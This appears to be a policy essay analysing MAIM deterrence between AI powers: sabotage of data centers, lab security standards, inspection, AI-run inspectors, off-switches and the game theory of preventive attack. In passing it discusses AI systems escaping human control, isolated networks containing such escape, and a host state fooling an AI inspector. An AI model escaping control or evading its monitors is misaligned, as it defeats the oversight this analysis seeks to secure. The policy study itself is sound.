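Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain were still offline in mid-September, more than six months after the attack, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). The same week, Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that some of the losses were permanent.

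These attacks are much stronger evidence about physical sabotage than Stuxnet is about covert sabotage, because they hit large commercial data centers. Password policies and background checks would have made no difference. The attackers didn't need the hypersonic missiles that "Superintelligence Strategy" mentions, and the sites stayed down longer than Delaney's six months.

A strike on an AI project might turn out differently, however. The continuing conflict may have slowed the repairs, so the damage alone might have caused a shorter delay. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions, and many could. A lab with spare computing power elsewhere could do the same, so a data center might stay offline for six months while the project lost only a few weeks. The lab would lose chips and buildings, but it would probably keep its model, because the weights take up only a few terabytes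 and it could store a copy on a handful of drives at another site.

The strikes also don't show that a state would attack a data center in peacetime. Iran hit sites in neighbouring countries after the United States and Israel had started bombing it. A missile attack on the American or Chinese mainland would be a far graver step, and a government capable of launching one might not be willing to do so to stop an AI project.

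### Are kinetic attacks unnecessary?

Hendrycks and colleagues include missile strikes on their ladder but call them "likely unnecessary". They may mean that the threat of sabotage will keep states from racing, which could be true however secure the labs are, as long as the missile threat is believable. Or they may mean that hackers and insiders can carry out the sabotage instead, which would depend on poor lab security. They do rely on the ease of spying on most AI companies, and they urge states to develop cyberattacks as an alternative to missiles.

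At SL5, hackers and insiders would often fail. But a rival could still attack the electricity supply by computer, which is less drastic than a missile strike. Harris and Harris report Chinese-made parts in American substations, which suggests that China may already have a way to do this. Such an attack would be overt, but it needn't kill anyone in the data center.

A blackout stops a training run only until the power comes back, when the lab can resume from its last snapshot. To cause a delay of months, the attacker would have to destroy equipment that takes a long time to replace or keep attacking while the victim looked for the cause. The lab could also install its own generators. If the same grid supplies hospitals and homes, the victim may see a blackout as an attack on its population, which moves the rival closer to wider hostilities even if it didn't intend them.

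Even with strong lab security, a rival would still have options besides missiles, though the more reliable options are also more dangerous. It would have a doubtful chance of poisoning data or hardware, a better chance of cutting the power for a while, and a very good chance of destroying an ordinary building.

### Going underground

The obvious way for a state to remove the missile threat as well is to bury the data center. Besides the cost and the long construction time, Hendrycks and colleagues point to the difficulty of cooling one of the world's largest supercomputers underground. They also expect that a buried site would be extremely hard to enlarge if the project later needed ten times as many chips. This is a serious drawback because the computing power behind leading models has grown so quickly.

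The delay may matter more than the expense. If an ordinary data center took 18 months to build, an underground one that took three to five times as long would need 4.5 to 7.5 years. A state trying to win a race within that time would be better off building above ground and accepting the risk of attack. Even a finished bunker would need power and cooling, and an attacker could target any equipment left on the surface.

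These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will bury a frontier project soon, but they aren't permanent obstacles. A government might be willing to spend several hundred billion dollars if it thought its survival was at stake. Interest in burying data centers may also grow now that they have become targets in war. A country that buried its data centers to protect them from Iranian drones would also make them harder for everyone else to hit, which would undermine MAIM even if the country didn't intend to.

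### Spreading out

A state could instead divide its project among many sites. If it used ten data centers of equal size, destroying one would leave 90 percent of its computing power, and a rival would have to destroy five to cut that power in half. On the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, an attack on one data center is a kinetic attack, while a large attack on many belongs to wider hostilities, the top rung. The rival would therefore have to escalate to the top rung to do the same damage that a smaller attack could do to a project at a single site.

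Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that AI development might need less centralised computing in the far future. For now, training a single large model across distant sites is difficult because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data during training. Running copies of a finished model across sites is much easier because each copy can work on its own.

Strict protection against theft makes dispersed training even harder. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires each weight enclave to be in a single facility and bans direct network connections between enclaves. Data exceeding the cap on outgoing transfers has to travel between sites on encrypted drives. The task force admits that this could make training across several sites infeasible. One idea, which it calls speculative, is for sites to train separately and physically deliver updates to each other once a day. The task force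 might relax the rule if engineers could show that long-distance links were safe from the best state hackers, but Harris and Harris's intelligence sources doubt that they are.

A state that follows these rules gets better protection from thieves but has to keep each training run in one place, where a missile can reach it. Spreading the training across the country to survive an attack gives thieves more buildings to enter and more connections to tap. The state could reduce the problem by training each model at one secure site and then sending copies to enclaves elsewhere. Destroying the original site would then not remove the model or stop the copies from working. But in an intelligence recursion, those copies would be designing a successor, and the state would again need a great deal of computing power in one place to train it.

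## Must rivals be able to spy, or could inspection replace spying?

A rival that can destroy a data center still has to know which one to destroy, and when. From outside, thousands of AI systems designing their successors may look much like thousands answering customers' questions, since both tasks use a large building full of hot chips. MAIM therefore requires rivals to see inside AI projects, which is much harder when labs keep out spies. Supporters of MAIM hope that agreed inspection could eventually replace spying, so that labs could keep out thieves while still letting inspectors check their work.

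### Two ways to be wrong

A state that watches a rival's AI projects can make two mistakes. It can sabotage a harmless project (a false positive), which may start a needless conflict, or it can leave alone a project that is about to give the rival a decisive advantage or escape human control (a false negative).

Suppose that a country has 20 large AI projects and that one of them is secretly an intelligence recursion. A rival's spies recognise a recursion 90 percent of the time, but they also mistake a harmless project for one 10 percent of the time. On average, they will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 19 × 0.1 = 1.9 false ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

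0.9 / (0.9 + 1.9) ≈ 0.32

so about two alarms in three point to a harmless project. The table repeats the calculation for worse and better information. All the figures are invented.

| Rival's information | Recursions recognised | Harmless projects flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 60% | 20% | 14% |
| Fair | 90% | 10% | 32% |
| Good | 95% | 1% | 83% |

Would a government attack on the strength of an alarm that is probably false? Let *M* be the harm from missing a recursion and *F* the harm from attacking a harmless project. If attacks always work, attacking does less expected harm than waiting when the probability *p* that the project is dangerous satisfies

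*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

A government that thinks a miss would be ten times as bad as a mistaken attack should therefore attack once *p* exceeds 1/11, or about 9 percent. Even with the poor information in the table, *p* is above that threshold. A frightened government could reason correctly from what it knew, and 86 out of 100 such attacks would still hit harmless projects.

Poor information also weakens the threat of attack, because the threat restrains a government only if racing makes an attack more likely. If every alarm leads to an attack, then with good information a recursion has a 95 percent chance of being attacked, and any other project has a 1 percent chance. With poor information, the chances are 60 and 20 percent, so a state that holds back gives up the race and still faces a 20 percent chance of attack on each project.

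### Red lines that rivals can't see

Jason Ross Arnold gives an example of each error in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). In the false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing, when it is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. In the miss, American spies overlook a powerful new model design.

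Arnold worries that states will rely too much on counting chips and data centers, when better algorithms may matter just as much. Senior US policymakers said DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them when it was released in January 2025. DeepSeek had developed it for much less than American companies spent on frontier models. Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts across many labs, which would strain any intelligence agency. He thinks spying is probably easier for China, because American labs are badly secured and Chinese labs have close ties to their government.

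David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that rivals can't monitor the red line that Hendrycks proposes, fully automated AI research. AI systems take over research gradually, so a state could advance in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. If the line were drawn earlier, at the skills that make full automation possible, it would have to cover a great deal of ordinary development, because a model that is unusually good at programming will probably also be good at AI research. Developers also can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government would have to judge with much less information.

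Abecassis also finds the plan for getting better information circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of a maiming attack gives states leverage to demand inspections. But a state needs those inspections to tell when a rival has crossed the line, and until it can tell, it can't make the threat effectively. Abecassis sees only one way out, which is to threaten things that have no clear connection with dangerous AI, but other states would have reason to resist that as blackmail.

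Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that under most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. They also argue that a threat can deter without a precise trigger, as the American threat to answer a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons seems to do. They say poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. In their view, deterrence can start with each state's own spies and later develop into a system of agreed checks.

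That is a reasonable answer to the charge of circularity, because fear and rough intelligence might be enough to start negotiations. But months may not be enough time. If a rival needs four months to confirm that a recursion is under way, one to decide on a response and two to carry out the attack, a six-month recursion will finish first. Confirmation is easier now because security at most labs is, in Hendrycks and Khoja's words, "remarkably lax", and better security would make it take longer.

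### Can a hidden threat deter anyone?

The state running the project must also know that its rival can stop it, which is difficult if the rival relies on cyberattacks. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) distinguishes ordinary weapons from clandestine capabilities, which may stop working once an enemy learns about them. A tank is still useful after the enemy has seen it, but a cyberattack relies on a flaw that the enemy can repair. A state can't deter anyone with an attack it keeps secret. If it only claims to have one, the enemy may not believe it, and if it demonstrates the attack, the enemy can fix the flaw.

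The United States had this problem in the 1960s, when it was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines but kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make their submarines harder to find. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets, and the Americans needed years to regain even some of the tracking ability they had lost.

Green and Long suggest that a government deciding whether to reveal a secret capability ask how easily the enemy could respond and whether it has other ways to do the same job. Their *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) likewise finds that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they may be able to duplicate it and doubt that the adversary can counter it. A software flaw in an AI lab is easy to counter, since patching it may take almost no effort. Whether the state has other ways to do the job depends on how many ways into the lab it has found. A state with 30 unrelated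 ways in could reveal one to prove that it has access, but a state with only two would be foolish to do so.

Deception can help a state show a capability without giving away how it works. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft worked but fed it false information about how. Holmes (2020), reviewing the 2020 article in *Article Review 145*, similarly advises showing what you can do and hiding the technical details. A government could try this on an AI lab by sending it one of the lab's own confidential documents, which would prove the break-in without revealing the route. But the lab would look for the route and might close several others in the process. Revealing stealth was safer because the Soviets couldn't counter it with a software update.

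Hendrycks and Khoja think the general risk of sabotage can deter a state even if that state can never tell who is responsible. This is plausible while labs are obviously insecure, because leaders don't need a demonstration to believe that foreign agents can get in. It becomes less plausible as security improves. A government whose labs had reached SL5 might wrongly decide that its project was safe and start a recursion. A rival might then stop the recursion by exploiting a flaw it had kept secret for years, but the threat of sabotage would not have deterred the government from starting.

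States may also come to tolerate covert sabotage. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both carried on at a slower pace. He cautions that he has seen only a limited number of these games.

Missiles don't have this problem, since a state can display them without making them less effective. The threats that are easiest to show are therefore mostly the ones that lab security can't block. If deterrence required only a believable threat, secure labs would weaken MAIM less than the emphasis on cyberattacks in "Superintelligence Strategy" suggests. The greater harm to MAIM is that rivals lose information, because they can't use missiles to learn what a data center is doing.

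### Why states refuse inspectors

Agreed inspection could supply that information without anyone breaking in. But states have rarely accepted the checks that serious arms control requires. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating can't explain this, because a state can prove that it is complying by giving the other side enough access. The problem is that an inspector who visits a base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

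Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. Let τ be the chance that monitoring detects a secret attempt, and λ the chance that the attempt succeeds within one period. *G* is how much better off a successful cheat would be than one whose deal had collapsed, *k* is the cost of trying, and *S* is the value that the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or war. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future payoffs, a deal can remove the temptation to cheat if

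[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the most that a cheat can expect to lose, given that the deal ends if the attempt succeeds or if it fails and the monitor notices. The right side is what the cheat can expect to gain. With λ = 0.1, *S* = 10 and *k* = 1, monitoring has to catch at least a third of secret attempts if *G* is 50, and about 89 percent if *G* is 100. Sole possession of superintelligence would be enormously valuable, so a deal to prevent it would need very good monitoring.

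This sets a minimum level of monitoring, τ_min. There is also a maximum, τ_max, above which the monitoring state learns so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep the deal. States can agree on inspections only if

τ_min ≤ τ_max

Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed nothing of military value, rivals could always reach some deal, however tempted they were to cheat. This is encouraging for AI because rivals don't have to trust each other if engineers can design a check that reveals little besides whether each side is complying.

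Iraq is their clearest example of failure. It had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. By their account, Saddam Hussein's government believed that the United States would use information from the inspections to help overthrow it. The inspections never convinced the world that Iraq had given up its weapons, and this contributed to the 2003 invasion.

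Inspectors would find it easier to locate a frontier data center than to find out what its chips are computing. Coe and Vaynman point out that factories for nuclear material are large, few and slow, while the work of turning the material into a weapon is small and easy to disguise. A frontier data center is like the factory because it is hard to hide. Checking what its chips are computing is more like searching for weapons work, because the inspector has to look closely at activities that also have innocent uses.

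The two countries would also risk different secrets. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to harm a country's security less if it has a free press and civilian companies run the sites, so the United States might expose fewer military secrets than China. But if American labs are ahead, they have more techniques for an inspector to steal. Arnold warns that watching a rival's progress is hard to separate from copying it.

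Coe and Vaynman consider it a drawback if inspectors learn where to strike, but supporters of MAIM want each state to be able to disable the other's projects. They have less reason to mind if an inspector sees the cooling plant, as long as the inspector doesn't leave with the weights or the training methods.

### An inspector that gives only a verdict

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could do the inspecting. A program inside the lab would examine the code and the commands that staff run, then report only whether the project was keeping to the agreed limits. The lab could erase the program after each visit, so it wouldn't retain training methods as a human inspector would.

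An AI inspector could send very little information out of the lab. A yes-or-no verdict carries one bit, so weekly verdicts would add up to 52 bits a year, about enough to spell a six-letter word. That is too little to steal a model or even describe a training method. The inspector could therefore work alongside SL5's limits on outgoing data, and the lab could keep its secrets while its rival learned what it most needed to know.

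Both governments would have to trust the program, however. The host might suspect that it contained hidden code to corrupt a training run, while the visitor might suspect that the host was showing the program a fake project or altering its verdict. They could examine the code together beforehand, but then the host could study how to fool the program. In their most protected areas, SL5 labs run only code they have tested and signed, so a lab would have to approve a program that a rival government had helped to write.

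An AI inspector also sees only the computers it has access to. A state could open ten data centers to inspection and run its recursion in an eleventh. Chip location checks could make that harder. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that returns after *t* seconds means that the chip is no further away than

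*d* = *ct* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light. A delay of four milliseconds would put the chip within 600 kilometres. This can show that a chip hasn't left the country, but not what it is doing there. The check gives little away, because satellites can already see large data centers. But it needs an outside connection, which SL5 forbids on the networks where labs train their models, so a lab would have to make a narrow exception or let inspectors put a timing server on the site.

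None of these methods is ready yet. "Superintelligence Strategy" itself calls AI inspectors "speculative but increasingly plausible". Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that research on location checks and AI-assisted inspections gave an "early yet promising" picture of how they might work, though both have a stake in the answer. Arnold objects that AI verification tools don't yet exist and may not arrive until AI has passed the thresholds that matter.

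The outlook is still uncertain in 2026. *Making AI safer is not impossible*, a September 2026 article in the Hindustan Times, suggests that limits on training powerful AI might be harder to enforce than limits on nuclear stockpiles. It mentions a 2025 proposal to sell every AI training chip with an attached system that monitors its use, but notes that this would take time to set up and would give people a reason to hide things. Chips sold before the rule took effect would be a particular problem. If the world's stock doubled every year, they would make up only a quarter of the total after two years, but there would be as many of them as before, which might be enough for a secret project.

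The order therefore matters a great deal, because if labs adopt SL5 before inspection works, rivals will lose much of what they learn from spying and get nothing in return.

### Who would hold the off-switch?

Inspection tells a rival when to act but doesn't give it the means. For that, Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, without saying who would hold them. There are several possibilities:

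| Who can stop the project | Would it stop a government determined to race? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The rival alone | Yes, unless the owner disconnects it first | The rival may use it for commercial or political gain |
| Both governments acting together | No, because the owner would refuse | Rivals may feel safer than they are |
| A neutral body | Yes, if the body acts in time | Every attacker has the same office to target |
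| Either government, by refusing to renew a permit | Yes, unless the owner bypasses the permit check | Anyone who blocks the renewal message also stops the project |

For MAIM to work, a rival must be able to act without the owner's consent, so a switch that both governments must press is useless. Under all the other designs, a government would have to let someone else shut down some of its most valuable infrastructure. A state might accept this more readily if its rival did too, or if it feared losing control of its own AI and wanted someone else to be able to stop it.

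Any off-switch gives attackers a new way to interfere. If two governments each hold a key, and each has a 2 percent chance per year of losing it to a hacker or a spy, the chance that at least one key is stolen in a year is about 4 percent. If each key worked on every data center, a single theft could shut down AI services in both countries. Separate keys for each site would limit the damage but give officials more keys to guard.

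If an off-switch can only cut the power, terrorists who stole its key could cause an expensive outage but couldn't copy the model's weights. An unpatched flaw in the lab's network could let them do both. An off-switch is therefore a better way to keep a project open to sabotage than poor security is, because it sacrifices some availability but keeps the weights confidential. Engineers would have to keep the switch off the network that holds the weights, perhaps with a line that carries signals into the building but not out. Building the switch into the chips' software would be riskier, since a flaw there might let an attacker do more than turn the chips off.

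The owner still controls the building and could disconnect the switch before starting a recursion. If the switch reported tampering, the rival would have an unmistakable event to react to, as it would if a government expelled its inspectors. Either act would give rivals something close to the clear red line that Abecassis finds missing from MAIM. They would then need another way to stop the project, so an off-switch can't entirely replace the threat of attack.

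### Limits that rivals can check from outside

Abecassis would avoid much of this by drawing the red line far earlier. States would limit the manufacture of advanced chips or the amount of computing power in one place, instead of trying to detect automated research. Rivals could monitor both limits much more easily than they could monitor the research.

The naval agreements between the world wars offer some precedent. Coe and Vaynman note that Britain opposed the inspections needed for a general limit on arms because it feared exposing its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it didn't trust Germany. The most successful agreement of the period covered only the building of large warships, which each country's spies could count without any country opening its bases to inspectors.

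Such a limit would largely remove the conflict between security and deterrence, because labs could adopt SL5 while rivals could still count chip factories and big data centers. But states would have to give up or delay much of advanced AI, including its benefits, a sacrifice Abecassis accepts. "Superintelligence Strategy" instead proposes that countries keep competing in AI below the level of a recursion. A limit based on computing power would also become less reliable if better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, as Arnold expects.

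### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but they have not yet publicly discussed inspecting each other's projects. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments expected the next exchange by the end of November.

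US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the American aims before Trump's next meeting with Xi. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists them as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and warning each other of serious incidents. None of these requires either country to admit inspectors.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Neither side can easily verify that promise, since a computer that advises an officer may look like one that has replaced the officer. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports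 no major breakthrough and says that Washington had tightened its restrictions on AI technology for China days earlier. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump came out against global regulation that could constrain AI on the day of the meeting.

The incident channel could still prevent some false positives. If a Chinese data center suddenly went offline, or an American model attacked a Chinese company by accident, the government responsible could explain what had happened before the other assumed the worst. The channel would do little about false negatives, because a government hiding a recursion wouldn't report it.

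## Does hardening a lab prevent an attack or provoke one?

A rival that can steal the leading lab's models can keep up without sabotaging the lab. If the lab becomes secure enough to prevent this theft, it will also be harder to sabotage, but the rival will have more reason to try because it can no longer keep up by stealing.

In their defense of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Delaney likewise counts the chance to keep stealing models among China's reasons not to attack.

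China might even plan to come second in the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher, describes this possibility in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). China's leaders might let American companies build AGI first, copy it, and expect to put it to better use. In that case, they would give priority to espionage and see an attack as counterproductive. Labs that kept out Chinese spies would make this strategy unworkable.

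How much hardening a lab adds to a rival's motive to attack depends on what the rival could do with a stolen model. Delaney notes that China might be unable to compete even with the same models, because it has less computing power. Stealing a model also doesn't help a government that mainly fears the leader will lose control of its AI, because a copy gives no protection from the original.

### A worked example

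Some invented numbers show how the two effects combine. Let *q* be the chance that the leader gains a decisive lead, *L* the rival's loss if that happens, *s* the chance that an attack prevents it, and *c* the cost of attacking. An attack pays if

*s* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the rival would lose 100 if the lab gained a decisive lead. While the lab is easy to steal from, the rival can mostly keep up, so *q* is only 0.2. A covert attack succeeds with probability 0.6, and the rival loses 5 by launching it, so the expected net gain is 0.6 × 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 7. A missile strike is just as likely to succeed, but the rival loses 40 by launching it, so the expected net loss is 28.

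Hardening cuts the covert attack's chance of success to 0.1 but does not stop the missile. It also ends the thefts, so *q* rises. The table shows the results for a *q* of 0.5 and of 0.8.

| Lab | Chance of a decisive lead | Gain from a covert attack | Gain from a missile strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhardened | 0.2 | 7 | −28 |
| Hardened | 0.5 | 0 | −10 |
| Hardened | 0.8 | 3 | 8 |

At 0.5, a rival state would gain nothing from a covert hack and would lose from a missile strike, so hardening has prevented an attack. At 0.8, it would gain from either but more from the missile strike, so the same security measures have replaced a hack with a missile strike.

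With these numbers, the missile becomes the better choice once *q* passes 0.7. If *q* had stayed at 0.2, hardening would have made every attack a bad idea. Whether hardening prevents or provokes an attack therefore depends on how much theft was limiting the leader's advantage. Nobody outside the intelligence services can measure that, and the services may not be able to either.

### Retaliation and other omissions

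The example leaves out a lot, most importantly retaliation. Suppose a missile strike could start a war that would mean a loss of 1,000 for the rival, ten times its loss from losing the race. A 0.8 percent chance of such a war would be enough to cancel the expected gain of 8. A government considering a missile strike on the United States or China would surely put the risk higher than that.

A covert attack is harder to deter in this way. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that some attacks are too subtle or limited to risk nuclear retaliation, though neither side can be sure where the threshold lies. An attacker that expects to stay hidden may not fear retaliation. But Mueller adds that attacks small enough to hide may achieve less. He also doubts that a state could rely on threatening to respond in kind. A state that is losing the race might gladly give up its own AI project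 to destroy the leader's, so the leader would have to threaten something else that its rival values.

Hardening looks safer once the calculation includes retaliation. Better security blocks most covert attacks, and the fear of war discourages missile strikes. This reasoning can still fail if the rival's leaders are desperate. If they thought war would be no worse than losing the race, and counted each as a loss of 100, a missile strike would be worthwhile to them as long as the chance of war stayed below 8 percent. Mueller gives Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 as an example of strategic desperation.

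Mueller points out that deterrence by denial also requires attacks to be costly, because otherwise an attacker loses little by failing. If AI hacking tools cut the cost of a covert attempt from 5 to 1, at *q* = 0.5 the attacker would still gain an average of 4 per attempt, after costs, even if nine in ten attempts failed. A hardened lab might therefore face constant attempts.

The example also includes only the danger that the leader will win. Suppose there is a separate 0.3 chance that the leader loses control of its AI, which would also be a loss of 100 for the rival. With *q* at 0.5, the total chance of disaster is 0.8, and the rival again gains by firing the missile. But the isolated networks that keep out spies may also keep an AI from escaping. If they cut the chance of losing control to 0.1, the total would fall to 0.6 and the rival would lose 4 by firing. Good security could therefore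 give a rival one less reason to attack, if the rival knew about it and believed it worked.

Finally, the example assumes that only the state that is behind would attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge preventive war unlikely, but think a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's.

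Stealing a model could provoke a war as well as help prevent one. A stolen copy may reassure the thief, but it may also alarm the leading state, which would see its monopoly ending. The leading state could then attack the thief's data centers before the thief had put the model to use. A lab that prevents the theft removes that reason for war. Khoja, who counts theft as a type of maiming attack, considers how it helps the state that is behind, but the leading state's reaction matters too.

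### Attacking before the defence is finished

Hardening takes time, and a rival may decide to attack before the work is done. The political scientist James Fearon explained the general problem, which he called a commitment problem, in his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War". War is costly, so there should usually be a bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting. But a state that is growing stronger can't bind itself to honour the bargain later, when it could demand more. Its rival may therefore fight now, while it still has a good chance of winning.

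A leading AI power would face the same difficulty. It could promise that it only wanted to protect its labs from criminals and would never use its AI to dominate anyone, but nothing would hold it to that promise once its labs were secure and its lead was decisive.

In the worked example, suppose the rival learns that the lab will be secure in a year, after which *q* will be 0.8. A covert attack today still costs 5 and has a 0.6 chance of success. If success would prevent the decisive lead altogether, attacking now is worth

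0.6 × 0.8 × 100 − 5 = 43

An immediate attack was worth 7 before the announcement. The announcement makes it about six times as valuable, although the lab's models have not improved. The rival gains at most 8 by waiting, and probably less once it allows for retaliation.

That calculation exaggerates the danger, because most covert attacks only delay a project, and a lab that has just been hacked will probably speed up its security work. A rival with a year's warning would probably gain more by stealing as much as it could. It could also recruit employees before the vetting became stricter, and hide back doors in equipment before the lab began checking it. Some of that preparation might survive the hardening. Announcing better security is therefore most likely to cause a rush of espionage, with a smaller risk of a violent attack.

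Attacks on nuclear programs give some idea of how governments behave when they may soon lose the chance to attack. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before it began operating, partly because, it said, bombing a working reactor could spread radioactive material. About thirty years later, Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity" as it moved uranium enrichment into a mountain at Fordow. Israel didn't attack then. The United States bombed Fordow in June 2025, long after the site had opened, using bombs designed for deeply buried targets.

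Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. But neither Iran nor Iraq could answer an attack with nuclear weapons, as the United States and China can. The blogger thezvi argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that states have rarely attacked to prevent a threat, even when it would have made strategic sense. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it.

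A lab can shorten the dangerous period by doing the slow work early, as the SL5 Task Force recommends. But labs would have the most reason to complete the move to SL5 just before they automated AI research, and a rival that noticed might conclude that recursive self-improvement was about to begin. It would be safer to finish hardening years earlier, while nobody was close to a decisive lead, but labs would then have the least reason to accept slower research.

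Delaney suggests a way to make the leader's promise more believable. The United States could write into its AI models' governing rules that they must not help it overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build an AI without this safeguard. He thinks Washington may not want to accept such a strict limit. The rival would also have to check that the rule was in place and that engineers couldn't remove it, which would be difficult if the lab kept foreigners away from its models.

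A smaller shift in power would also reduce the temptation to strike early. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' volume, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear attack. Even a very good missile defence might not help, because an enemy could smuggle small nuclear weapons into the country. If a state with nuclear weapons can still protect its vital interests after losing the race, *L* is smaller than in the example. With *L* at 50, neither attack would be worthwhile even at *q* = 0.8.

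Whether Fearon is right matters less than what leaders believe, so Mueller advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate AGI's military value. He admits that the US government has less influence over the exaggeration than the companies and individuals who do it to attract investment.

### The missile defence treaty

States have sometimes agreed to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues take their precedent from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. It allowed each country to defend only its capital and one field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each, and banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. A 1974 agreement reduced the limit to one area per country. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow, while the United States built a site to protect silos in North Dakota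 and closed it in 1976.

The two countries checked compliance without inspectors, using their own satellites and other sensors. The treaty prohibited interfering with these or deliberately hiding from them, and a joint commission dealt with complaints. New early-warning radars had to be on a country's borders and face outward, but in 1983 the United States found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down. The complaint took six years to settle, but the radar also took years to build. A lab can change who has access to its weights in an afternoon, and satellites would not detect the change.

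The two countries gave up less under the treaty than it may seem, because neither knew how to build a defence that would stop a large attack. Mueller writes that the laws of physics did far more to keep the United States vulnerable than any enthusiasm for being a hostage. AI labs are in a similar position while SL5 is out of reach. The treaty is much weaker evidence about whether states would give up a defence that worked.

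The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended in a dispute about much the same problem that labs now face. In December 2001, George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would withdraw, and it left in June 2002. He said the treaty hindered the government's efforts to protect Americans from missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states. Washington insisted that a small defence couldn't stop Russia's thousands of missiles, but Russia wasn't convinced that the defence would stay small. A day after the treaty ended, Russia declared it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty on reducing nuclear weapons. In 2018, Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as a response to American missile defence.

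Limiting a defence to weaker attackers should be easier with missiles than with computer security. Russia had so many more missiles than any rogue state that a defence could in principle stop a rogue state's attack but barely affect Russia's. The gap between a rogue state's best hackers and a superpower's is narrower. In 1997, American and Russian officials agreed to distinguish permitted missile defences from banned ones partly by the speed and range of the targets used in tests, though the agreement never took effect. It's hard to think of an equally measurable way to distinguish security against terrorists from security against China.

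AI labs also have commercial reasons for security, since they want to protect their customers' data and models that cost a great deal to train. By contrast, governments owned the missile defences that the treaty limited, and no company needed an interceptor to run its business. To keep the labs vulnerable to China, Washington would have to forbid American companies from protecting their property as well as they could. Mueller argues that deliberately making private firms vulnerable would be politically difficult, and that the size and redundancy of the American AI industry would make it physically difficult too.

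The precedent fits buried data centers much better than network security. Few would be built, satellites could watch the digging, and most companies don't want one. An agreement on such data centers might be feasible, but it wouldn't preserve the ability to carry out covert sabotage.

### Does stopping cost as much as losing?

These arguments work only if the threat of sabotage deters states, and some RAND researchers doubt that it does. In March 2025, soon after "Superintelligence Strategy" appeared, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr published a critique of MAIM. Their main objection, as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, is that a state that halts its AI development bears "essentially the same costs" as the victim of a maiming attack. Since the state loses its program either way, it might as well race and hope that the attack fails.

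We can write this as another inequality. Let *V* be the value of winning the race, *R* the value of what a state keeps if it holds back, *s* the chance that rivals stop it if it races, and *d* any damage they do beyond ending the program. Racing pays if

(1 − *s*)*V* − *s* × *d* > *R*

If holding back means giving up AI altogether, *R* is zero. If the attack also does no other damage, *d* is zero, and racing is the better choice if the attack has any chance of failing. The RAND researchers describe this situation. MIRI's checklist for successful deterrence includes the same requirement, that the threat outweigh what the state could gain.

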